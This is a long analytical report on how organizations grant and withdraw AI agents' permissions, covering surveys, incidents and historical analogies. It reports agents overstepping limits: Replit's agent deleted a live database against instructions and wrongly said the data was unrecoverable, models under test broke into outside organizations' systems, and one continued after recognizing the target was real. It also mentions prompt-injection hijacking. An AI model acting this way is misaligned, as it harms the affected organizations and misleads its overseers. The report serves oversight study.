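The most detailed figures are for security work. Among Darktrace's respondents, 14% let AI act alone, 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% let it only recommend actions. Executives were slightly more likely than other staff to believe their AI had high autonomy (18%), so surveys of leaders alone may overstate autonomy a little. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) found that 84% of 100 security leaders agreed agents should do first-line security work, such as sorting alerts, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. Illumio's figure of 32% is higher, probably because it concerns investigations, which mostly involve reading, and because it measures comfort.

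The sponsored article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) reports that 91% of security practitioners plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027. However, Gartner relied on similar plans for its forecast about personal phones, which turned out to be wrong.

Outside security, Dynatrace found the most autonomy in data processing and customer service. HFS asked where agents had achieved the most measurable success, and 50% named IT operations and 42% named customer support. Risk and compliance was named by 20%, and purchasing and supply chains by 11%. IT operations and customer support both have many routine requests and an obvious person to take over when the agent gets stuck.

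The industry figures show where companies use agents, but they include little information about approvals. HFS concluded that research, monitoring and analysis lead in every sector because they require little delegated authority. That fits insurers, whose most common use was monitoring and reporting (26%). It fits manufacturers and financial services firms less well, since 36% of manufacturers used agents to optimize production and the most common use in financial services was markets and trading (24%). An agent used for production or trading might only make recommendations, or it might change a machine's settings or place an order.

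None of these figures measures reversibility directly, but Netskope's list of systems comes close:

| System that agents can write to | Share of organizations | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration tools | 53% | Post or edit something that staff can usually correct |
| Email | 40% | Send a message that nobody can reliably take back |
| Code repositories | 25% | Add faulty code, which programmers can undo if they notice it in time |
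| Identity providers | 8% | Give an outsider access to many other systems |

Organizations evidently guard the identity provider, the system that controls who can log in to everything else. But more of them let agents write to email than to code, although a bad code change is much easier to undo. Familiarity and convenience may matter as much as reversibility. (The right-hand column is a general assessment and not part of Netskope's survey.)

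Illumio's respondents distinguished less between actions. Of them, 32% were comfortable with AI investigating an incident and 26% with AI changing people's access, even though changing access can let an intruder in. Perhaps about a quarter of respondents are comfortable with almost any use of AI. In Netskope's survey, only 8% had agents that could write to an identity provider, less than a third of Illumio's 26%. The two questions don't match exactly, because an agent can change access within a single application without writing to an identity provider, but the gap is a reason to discount answers about comfort. Zheng and colleagues described how, at ExxonMobil, by contrast, the difficulty of undoing a mistake directly determined what agents could do.

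### Typical practice in late 2026

The typical medium-sized or large organization probably has several agents that read company data and draft or recommend things, and a few that complete routine tasks alone. A person still approves most actions that could do serious damage, at least officially. This is mainly levels 2 and 3 on Gartner's scale, with level 4 for selected tasks.

| Share of organizations that… | Best estimate | Plausible range |
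|---|---|---|
| Use AI agents in some form | 80% | 70–90% |
| Let an agent take at least some actions without approval | 60% | 45–75% |
| Let an agent make consequential changes to live systems unchecked | 25% | 15–35% |

These ranges are judgments, wider than sampling error alone would require. The first estimate follows Microsoft and Baron. The second is below Illumio's 70% and Dynatrace's 77% because Illumio's figure may include AI systems that aren't agents, and Dynatrace's includes agents that companies hadn't finished building. The third is close to the 26% of Illumio's respondents who allow at least autonomous actions in production. Some of those actions are surely trivial, which pulls the estimate down, but Illumio's cautious respondents may allow some autonomous actions too, which pulls it up. Darktrace's 14% sets the lower end of the range.

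All three estimates count organizations, so a company with one unchecked agent weighs as much as one with a thousand. The share of agents' *actions* that nobody checks could be much higher or lower than 25%. Researchers would need complete logs from a representative group of companies to measure it, and only about half of companies say they could produce such logs.

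## Incidents involving AI agents, and who tightened permissions afterwards

Surveys cover what companies let their agents do, but seldom which permissions the companies have withdrawn. Incidents are better evidence of withdrawals, because after each one somebody had to decide whether agents would keep the permissions that had caused the trouble. Between July 2025 and November 2026, the usual decision was to keep the permissions and add limits.

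### Replit's deleted database and the OpenClaw bans

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

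Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had the access to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from the ones programmers experiment on. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. The separation added a condition that many software companies already applied to their human programmers.

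In September 2025, within two months of narrowing its agent's access, Replit released a version that it advertised as able to work alone for longer, up to 200 minutes. Customers didn't visibly leave after the incident. Replit said its annualized revenue had grown from less than $3 million to $150 million in under a year, but much of that growth came before the incident, so it is weak evidence of how customers reacted.

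Employers restricted OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. It can read email, open files and run commands with whatever access its owner has. It became popular very quickly in late January 2026, and in February Wired reported that a Meta executive had told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Valere, a software company, banned it, then about a week later let a research team test it on an old computer. The South Korean internet companies Kakao and Naver also restricted it.

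These bans were mostly precautions, like JPMorgan's restriction on ChatGPT. It's debatable whether they withdrew any permission, because most of these employers had never approved OpenClaw and had only tolerated it for a few days. As with chatbots, a safer version followed quickly. In March, Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with limits that a company can set. It's unclear how many employers then relaxed their bans.

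### Two accounts of what Amazon did

In March 2026, more than 22,000 people reported problems with Amazon's website and app, and some couldn't check out or see prices. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about recent outages. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes at length from an email and a briefing note for the meeting that the newspaper had seen. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

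Amazon denied this to Fortune, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

| Point | Financial Times, from internal documents | Amazon, to Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting | A "deep dive" into outages, which staff had to attend although it was normally optional | A regular weekly review of operations |
| The part AI played | "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" | Only one incident involved AI, and none involved code that AI had written |
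| Senior sign-off | Required for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Not required |

The accounts of the meeting are compatible, since a weekly meeting can have an unusual agenda. The accounts of AI's role may be compatible too, because an engineer who follows an AI assistant's bad advice makes an AI-assisted change even if AI wrote none of the code. But "trend" suggests more than one incident, and the note listed AI as one factor among others, so it is unclear how many outages its author blamed on AI.

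The two sides contradict each other about the sign-off rule. One guess is that the note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, set out a rule that Amazon then dropped or never enforced. Fortune's summary of the Financial Times report fits that explanation, because it describes the rule as something the meeting would introduce. Another guess is that Treadwell meant the rule to apply only to certain teams.

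The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* treats the rule as established, and so does Orosz, who published six days after Amazon's denial appeared in print. Both rely on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm its account. The rule is best counted as a reported added condition that Amazon denies. If the rule existed, it restored an approval that other companies were removing, but it also risked approval fatigue among the senior engineers who had to read everyone else's changes.

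An earlier incident in Amazon's cloud business is easier to interpret. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to calculate their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Orosz infers that an engineer had given Kiro overly broad permissions and holds the engineer responsible. Amazon also blamed misconfigured access, not AI. It said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and nobody disputes that it added this condition.

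Neither episode seems to have reduced the use of agents. Orosz says Amazon strongly encourages engineers to use them for as much work as possible. An engineering manager at Meta said that how much AI an engineer used had become one factor in performance reviews. Engineers reviewed this way have a personal reason to keep using agents even when their employer adds checks.

### Models under test that entered other organizations' systems

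On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and by July 30 had found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta also disclosed that a model under test had entered an outside organization's systems.

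These were tests of hacking ability, in which a developer asks a model to break into a simulated target. The models ran without the safeguards that block such activity for ordinary customers. In the Anthropic cases, there was no internet connection according to the instructions, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents more of an operational failure than OpenAI's, in which the models had to escape.

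The error doesn't explain everything the models did. An older model concluded that it had reached a real company's systems but carried on in all four runs concerned. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases, though whether there is one matters to customers deciding how far to trust newer models.

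Nobody caught these intrusions at the time. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, that the company's first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. About half of the companies in the Illumio survey keep less thorough records and probably could not have done that search.

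Internet access made a large difference to how often things went wrong. Anthropic's first search found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since an action can be out of scope without being a break-in. Still, one run in five is far too many to rely on the model to stay within scope on its own.

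### What the developers restricted

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs of a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes what had resumed by then. The last row below comes from Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

| What Anthropic stopped | For how long | Terms of return |
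|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity tests | Briefly; running again by August 31 | An automatic check that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 | No internet by default, written limits for the model and live monitoring |
| Higher-risk training of unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some of it | A similar automatic check; some training environments also need a manual review |
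| Live internet access in all internal tests | From October, with no end date | Anthropic must first confirm that its new monitoring works reliably |

In its terms for outside testers, Anthropic asks them to confirm that each task is possible, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. This check is also useful outside testing. The refund agent could be unable to complete its task whenever the store's payment system is down, and an approval rule that covers only refunds might not cover whatever it tried instead.

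The October cut-off followed incidents that Anthropic considered much less severe than the summer's, with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and accessing data behind a website's paywall. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic still imposed a broader restriction than in July, when it stopped only cybersecurity tests. By October it had probably lost confidence that it could identify the risky tests in advance.

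Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't disclose how many incidents it found or what share of runs they occurred in, so outsiders can't judge whether the restriction was proportionate. Anthropic says the new monitoring blocked every case the company described. This was a necessary test, but an easy one because the people who built the monitoring already knew about those cases.

The UK institute also changed its rules and no longer connects its cybersecurity tests to the internet by default, though it may still allow a connection for particular tests.

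All these restrictions applied to the developers and their testers. Anthropic's rules for outside partners exempt customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so companies that used Claude to answer customers or write software were unaffected. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping."

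Anthropic had also been tightening its security since April, before it knew of any intrusion. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to its models' files or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The engineers could return once their teams had met set criteria, and most teams had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked its tests, especially those that outside partners ran. It had focused on protecting valuable systems, but the incidents came from test environments that contained nothing worth stealing.

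### Banks

US banks have restricted agents that belong to other companies and, separately, agents of their own.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on October 22 that unvetted AI agents were getting into US customers' bank accounts. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents, according to Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*. The banks say they have trouble telling whether an agent is doing what a customer authorized or has gone rogue. They may also have a commercial reason to keep out software that could move a customer's savings to a competitor.

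A complete block counts as a withdrawal, at least for customers who were already using an agent, and a partial restriction counts as an added condition. Either could turn out to be a pause. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, told Daly that banks are right to limit agents until an agent can prove who authorized it and for what. The alliance is developing credentials to prove this, and if they work, the banks' stated objection largely disappears. But the credentials depend on digital identity documents, which the US leaves to the states, and Daly lists only six states that offer a driver's license on a phone.

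How banks treat their own agents is more relevant to how much autonomy organizations will allow. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Crosman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* that it hadn't directly affected the financial industry but was a warning to banks deploying agents. Several banks then set up teams to examine their own systems. Reuters reported in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) that large and mid-sized banks were tightening controls by November 23.

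The strength of the evidence varies by measure, because Reuters relied on unnamed sources:

- Four sources said banks were limiting what their agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems.
- Two said banks were restricting agents' credentials and keeping test environments apart from daily operations.
- One said banks were limiting how long agents could keep working and were preparing backup plans in case they had to shut an agent down.

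These measures add conditions to the use of agents, reducing both their access and the time they run unattended. The backup plans suggest that banks expect to keep using agents, since a bank needs such a plan only for something its operations depend on. The plans could also be routine caution, because banks make backup plans for most systems.

One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. This is the only direct report of lower use after any of these incidents. It concerns only the latest models, and a bank that delays adopting one may run just as many agents on an older model. Reuters doesn't put a number on the effect, and the source's impression may reflect only the few banks they know.

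Banks may have to review permissions often even if nothing goes wrong. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, the IT auditors' association, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls whenever an agent gets an updated model, a new tool, different instructions or a wider mandate, with more effort where the risk is greater. A bank that followed this advice would review permissions with each new model, and might tighten them temporarily.

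### Microsoft's advice and the Binance theft

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. The Next Web reported that Nadella also wanted an authorized person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

Companies can treat agents like insiders and still give them broad powers. They already do this with finance directors, limiting the possible damage with spending caps, audits and a second signature. Nadella's approach would let them give agents similar powers on similar terms, which would suit Microsoft because it sells agents. Microsoft has also described permissions that narrow as risk rises. For example, the refund agent might pay small claims alone on a normal day but need approval for each one after a sudden run of claims from new accounts.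 Both proposals add conditions to agents' permissions, but neither shows that a customer has taken a permission away.

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to The Record. The theft may illustrate Nadella's worry about compromised insiders. Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the takeover of an AI tool.

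The dispute is about how much the tool mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the hackers could have taken every other step without AI. That makes the theft poor evidence that AI gives attackers new powers. It could still be good evidence that an internal tool with wide access is dangerous because, as with the Drift tokens, whoever controls it can reach everything it can. But if hackers with months to prepare would have found another way in, tighter permissions for the tool might only have delayed them. We can't count the case as any kind of reversal without knowing what Binance did with its AI tools afterwards.

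### Restrictions and loosening in the same months

| Who acted | What they restricted | How long | Type | Did use fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Its agent's access to live databases during development | No end planned | Added condition | No sign of it |
| Employers that barred OpenClaw | One agent on work computers | Unclear; about a week before Valere allowed a test | Withdrawal, sometimes with exceptions | Probably, for this one product |
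| Amazon's retail business (disputed) | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Amazon denies the rule | Added condition, if it existed | No sign of it |
| Amazon's cloud business | Access to live systems without peer review | No end announced | Added condition | No sign of it |
| Anthropic, July and August | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Days to weeks; longer for some training | Pause, then added conditions | Yes, for a time |
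| Anthropic, October | Internet access in internal tests | No end date | Pause | Internet use in tests stopped |
| UK AI Security Institute | Standard internet access in cybersecurity tests | No end announced | Withdrawal of a default | Probably, for internet use in tests |
| Five large US banks | Other companies' agents in customers' accounts | No end announced | Withdrawal or added condition | Probably |
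| Several US banks | Their own agents' access and working time | No end announced | Added condition | One source reports slower adoption of new models |
| Microsoft (proposals) | Agents' powers when risk is high | Not applicable | Added condition | Not applicable |

None of these organizations stopped using agents. The only things they cut off completely were software they hadn't chosen, such as OpenClaw and the outside agents in bank accounts, and an internet connection in a test. When a company's own agent caused the trouble, or might have, the company restricted it but kept using it.

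Meanwhile, permissions for everyday business use kept loosening. Anthropic made automatic checks the default for its largest customers within weeks of disconnecting its own tests from the internet. Seventy percent of Illumio's respondents had dropped at least one approval over the past year. Amazon, the company at the center of the March dispute, began selling its refund agents in December.

Anthropic's two decisions contradict each other less than they seem to, because the models involved in the summer's intrusions lacked their normal safeguards, while its customers have both those safeguards and the automatic check. This explanation fits the October cases less well. The review that found them had expanded beyond hacking tests to tests of ordinary tasks in which models were deliberately given internet access, and Anthropic's report also covered its staff's own use of Claude. An agent that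 fills in the wrong form during a test might do the same for a customer.

The restrictions may still spread. Illumio's respondents may have stopped requiring approvals before the July disclosures. The banks took about four months after those disclosures to adopt the controls that Reuters described, and other industries may be slower because they have fewer security staff and less demanding regulators. On the other hand, a bank that limits its agents after a famous intrusion is more likely to make the news than one that stops requiring approval for password resets, so loosening may be underreported.

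## What separates the permissions that lasted from those that were reversed

After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, most organizations kept their agents and added limits, as cloud customers had done after the Capital One theft. But brokers' clients, soldiers and Office users lost permissions they had relied on for years. The table compares the cases on the five questions, with agents in the last row.

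| Permission | Objection | What pushed against it | Terms | Incidents | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data in the public cloud | Customers can't check the provider's security themselves | Speed, aging hardware, orders from executives | Outside audits, divided responsibility | Capital One, 2019; US government email, 2023 | Added conditions; some applications moved back |
| Employees' own phones | Lost devices, leaked data | Executives and staff who already used them | Remote wiping, separate work areas | Many small losses | Some employers switched to company phones |
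| Online software with access tokens | IT doesn't know what staff have connected | Staff who could sign up without IT | Checks after adoption, platforms' rules | Cambridge Analytica; Drift, 2025 | Withdrawal for some apps and data, pauses for others |
| Workplace chatbots | Confidential data leaves the company | Demand from staff | Company accounts, no training on company data | Samsung's leak, 2023 | The best-known company bans mostly ended; government bans on DeepSeek spread |
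| Unfiltered market access | A faulty program could trade without limit | Traders' need for speed, competition among brokers | Automatic checks run by the broker | Trading errors from 2008 on | Withdrawal |
| USB drives in the US military | They spread malware | Troops with poor network connections | Approved drives only | agent.btz, 2008 | Withdrawal, partly undone after 15 months |
| Office macros from the internet | Opening a file can infect a computer | Businesses that relied on macros | A block with exemptions | Melissa, 1999, and many later infections | Withdrawal by default |
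| AI agents, to December 2026 | Mistakes, excess access, actions nobody approved | Convenience, approval fatigue, vendors' interests | Automatic checks, sandboxes, narrower access | Replit, 2025; Hugging Face, 2026 | Mostly added conditions and pauses |

### Why organizations loosened permissions

Competition doesn't help a forecaster tell which permissions will last. It was strongest among brokers, who risked losing their fastest clients if they refused unfiltered access, yet the SEC ended that permission for every broker at once. Competition mainly affects how fast a permission spreads. Firms can also copy one another's caution. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Finnish security managers who followed other firms when they chose security products. If the largest banks limit their agents, smaller banks may well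 do the same.

Permissions were easier to reverse when someone could withdraw them centrally. Staff had come to depend on USB drives and macros, but the Pentagon could collect its drives and Microsoft could change a default setting. Personal phones, online software and chatbots were harder to remove because staff used them before anyone approved them, and an employer couldn't easily keep work email off a phone it didn't own. Most business agents run through a vendor's software, so in this respect they are closer to macros than to phones. In TechNadu, Shashwat Sehgal of P0 Security draws a different lesson from the early cloud, that access granted for speed tends to become permanent. That is probably true where nobody reviews the access, but anyone who controls it centrally can still switch it off.

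Outside assurance separates the cases better. Cloud providers had independent audits, and the companies that approved chatbots often had contracts about the use of their data. Some brokers offering unfiltered access had only their clients' word. The Army would allow drives again only if the government had approved them. But no outsider audited employees' phones, and FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High largely because agencies already used it. Perhaps a permission needs some control that security staff can point to in order to last, whoever provides it. Agents have automatic checks and sandboxes, but no audit yet that customers accept as widely as a SOC 2 report.

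### Who bears the harm

A firm that loosens a permission keeps the time it saves, while much of the cost of a breach may fall on its customers. Walton College's *To Catch a Breach* gives the example of Jason Spaltro, Sony's director of information security, who in 2007 ruled out spending $10 million to prevent a loss of $1 million that might never happen. That is sound arithmetic if the $1 million includes everyone's losses, but a firm has little reason to count losses that it doesn't bear. (Hackers later broke into Sony Pictures.)

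Investors don't punish breached firms much. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found that disclosing a breach lowered a company's share price by less than 0.3% on average, after allowing for movements in the market. The loss is larger when outsiders steal sensitive data. Stulz's *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* describes a study of attacks between 2005 and 2014, in which firms that lost personal financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers, lost 1.12% of their market value over three days, or $607 million on average. The dollar figure mostly reflects very large firms, since a 1.12% fall equals $607 million only at a company worth about $54 billion.

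The evidence on whether companies lose sales after a breach is mixed. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that revenue fell at 302 stores of a US retailer over the 20 weeks around the disclosure of a large breach. Stulz and four coauthors found slower sales growth after attacks, particularly at large firms and retailers. The one retailer may have been lucky, or 20 weeks may be too short to notice slower growth. Chief executives don't lose much after a breach. According to Information Age's *Firms pay more to bosses following a security breach*, researchers at Warwick Business School found that they were no more likely to be fired and tended to earn more several years later, although Stulz reports that boards reduced the share of their pay that came from bonuses.

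Organizations seem to have reversed permissions more slowly when the harm fell on others. The military suffered from agent.btz itself and banned USB drives within the month. Microsoft took almost 23 years to block macros, which mostly harmed its customers. Unfiltered access endangered everyone in the market, so brokers had little reason to stop offering it on their own, and the SEC had good reason to make them stop. This suggests that a store will tighten an agent's permissions quickly if the agent overpays refunds, but more slowly if it exposes customers' addresses.

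### Long periods without visible harm

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase *normalization of deviance* to describe how an organization comes to treat a known fault as acceptable. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping between segments of the booster rockets. In the hours before launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

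Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. The documents showed instead that NASA had followed its procedures. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her conclusion that engineers and managers had together come to define the situation in a way that let them carry on. It happened gradually:

1. After a flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which they hadn't expected.
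2. They looked for the cause, applied a fix such as heat-resistant putty, and judged the seals safe to fly.
3. A later shuttle returned with less damage or none, which seemed to confirm the fix.
4. When erosion recurred, it was familiar, and engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.
5. Senior reviewers relied on the engineers' analysis, so each review endorsed the previous judgment.

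NASA did halt flights when a danger was clear. Vaughan's *System Effects* gives the example of a cracked fuel duct, which NASA repaired before flying again. The O-ring evidence was easier to tolerate because it was ambiguous, and a full investigation would have delayed the schedule. NASA made many reforms after the Challenger accident, but some lapsed and later budget decisions undid others. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia to another problem it already knew about, foam breaking off the fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam had come off one part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

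People also take too much comfort from near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers tend to count a near miss as a success, even when only chance prevented a failure. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. If the true risk had been 10% per flight, there would still have been about an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). Likewise, a store whose agent has handled 1,000 refunds without a serious mistake can't rule out a rate of one in every 500, since an agent with that rate would have about a 14% chance of the same clean record (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14). At that rate, an agent that issued 10,000 refunds over a weekend would make about 20 serious mistakes.

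In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), a programmer who had long worried about the same thing, quotes his main argument. A language model doesn't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker controls some of what it reads, yet companies increasingly let its output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human oversight and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Shostack (2026) agreed in *Secure By Design roundup* and added that people were accepting defenses for AI that would be shocking anywhere else.

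Willison summarizes normalization of deviance as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. Vaughan found that NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed the rules, which is more troubling for a company that uses agents. Such a company could loosen its agents' permissions one approved change at a time and end up granting permissions it would never have agreed to all at once.

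The argument fits programmers who stop reading approval requests better than it fits the move to automatic checks. Anthropic tested its check against dangerous commands before making it the default, so it had more evidence than a few months without incidents. A lack of incidents also doesn't explain every loosening of restrictions, since organizations kept expanding their use of the cloud through well-publicized breaches. But Vaughan's distinction between clear and ambiguous dangers fits how companies have responded to agents' mistakes. Developers paused tests or training after models broke into other organizations' systems, while programmers routinely tolerate an agent that goes slightly beyond its instructions.

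### What the withdrawn permissions had in common

The next table tests four explanations for reversal. It includes Drift because Salesforce withdrew that one connection while online software as a whole survived.

| Permission | Could one body end it? | Could it go without the rest? | Was there a substitute? | Did people trace harm to it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered market access | Yes, the SEC | Yes | Access through a broker's checks | Partly | Withdrawal |
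| Macros from the internet | Yes, Microsoft | Yes | Trusted folders and signed macros | Yes | Withdrawal by default |
| Drift's connection to Salesforce | Yes, Salesforce | Yes | Other sales chatbots | Yes | Withdrawal |
| Military USB drives | Yes, Strategic Command | Partly; the ban also covered disks and memory cards | In offices, but often not in the field | Yes | Withdrawal, partly undone |
| Capital One's use of the cloud | Yes, in principle, its regulator | No | Three old data centers | Yes | Added conditions |
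| Microsoft-hosted government email | Yes, in principle, the government | No | Few at that scale | Yes | Added conditions |
| Employees' own phones | Each employer, with difficulty | Yes | Company phones | Sometimes | Mixed |
| Public chatbots at work | Each employer | Yes | Few at first, company versions later | At Samsung | Bans, then approved versions |

Traceable harm is a poor predictor of whether a permission will be reversed, and mostly affects when someone acts. Investigators knew how hackers had entered Capital One's systems and the government mailboxes, but both customers stayed with the cloud. The SEC, however, proposed its rule months before the flash crash, when nobody had blamed a disaster on unfiltered access.

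Every withdrawal in the table involved one body with the power to act, so having such a body may be close to necessary. It isn't sufficient, since the regulator that fined Capital One could probably have restricted its use of the cloud but ordered better risk management instead. The combination of a narrow permission and a good substitute seems to matter most. After the withdrawals, traders could still trade, and accountants could still run their own macros. Troops in the field had no good substitute for USB drives, and that ban was partly lifted.

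By this test, organizations are unlikely to stop agents from acting altogether, because too much work would stop with them. A narrower permission, such as an agent's ability to change who can log in to company systems, is more likely to be reversed. One vendor could withdraw it from every customer, employees could make the changes themselves, and the agent's other work would continue. Companies could also replace autonomy by having people approve each action, but this becomes less workable as agents are given more work than people can review.

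### What firms do after a breach

Researchers have studied breached firms in much larger samples than this set of cases, usually with a method called *difference-in-differences*. They measure how breached firms changed, then subtract the change at similar firms that had no breach. This removes trends that affect all firms, such as rising spending on security.

Hajizada and colleagues matched each of 102 US organizations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 to an organization of similar size in the same industry. They then counted how many of five security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) each group covered with at least one product.

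| | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.54 | 2.42 | 0.88 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.42 |

The changes differ by about 0.47 in the unrounded data, so an attack roughly doubled the normal growth. Attacked organizations also covered 0.86 more of 12 product categories than they otherwise would have. The increase in the total number of products, about 1.5, could be due to chance.

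After a data breach, firms look for staff as well as products. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) found that breached firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs, with the largest effect after three months. Breaches of paper records had no such effect, which makes it more likely that the digital breaches caused the increase. Advertisements for lawyers and public-relations staff rose by a similar amount. Firms shifted toward security staff when a breach attracted more news coverage and online searches, so publicity about AI agents' failures may influence whether companies fix the cause or focus on protecting their reputation.

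Most breaches are too small to change much. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used survey responses from 722 UK firms about their most disruptive breach of the past year. Only about 4% said they had increased security spending as a result. Others may have made inexpensive changes to passwords, access or training. The typical breach probably cost no more than a few thousand pounds. Each step up the survey's 12-step cost scale multiplied the odds of higher spending by about 1.27 (e^0.237). The effect of cost seemed stronger when an outsider had discovered the breach, but that result is fragile because only about 30 firms raised spending.

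*Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports the result most relevant to agents. Breached firms spent more intensively on IT but made fewer new IT investments. Firms that highly valued innovation cut back less. The Warwick researchers also found lower research and development spending for up to five years, and Stulz and coauthors found some evidence of lower capital spending.

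This research suggests that a company whose agent causes a serious breach will add controls and delay its next agent project, which would temporarily slow the loosening of permissions at that company. It is weaker evidence about companies that only read about the breach, and none of it included a count of permissions.

### Whether agents belong in this reference class

The earlier cases are a fair guide to how organizations react to a useful but risky permission, but a poorer guide to what an agent might do with it.

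Unlike a cloud server, which runs the program its customer installs, an agent chooses its own actions. Nobody can forbid every bad action in advance, so owners have more reason to limit what an agent can access. Agents' access will therefore probably widen more slowly than it did for earlier software.

A stranger's email can also hijack an agent without a stolen password, much as a stranger's spreadsheet could run a macro. Vendors could copy Microsoft's treatment of macros and require approval only when an agent acts on material from outside the company. The risk lowers the forecast for agents that handle strangers' messages and makes their permission to act on those messages more likely to be withdrawn. It may be shrinking, since all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts to hijack Claude Code in auto mode failed. But Rehberger's warning applies here too, because a determined attacker would keep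 trying new methods.

Nobody could review each order from a fast trading program, and the SEC's rule relied on automatic checks instead. The speed of AI agents should likewise raise the forecast for automatic limits and lower the forecast for a return to human approval.

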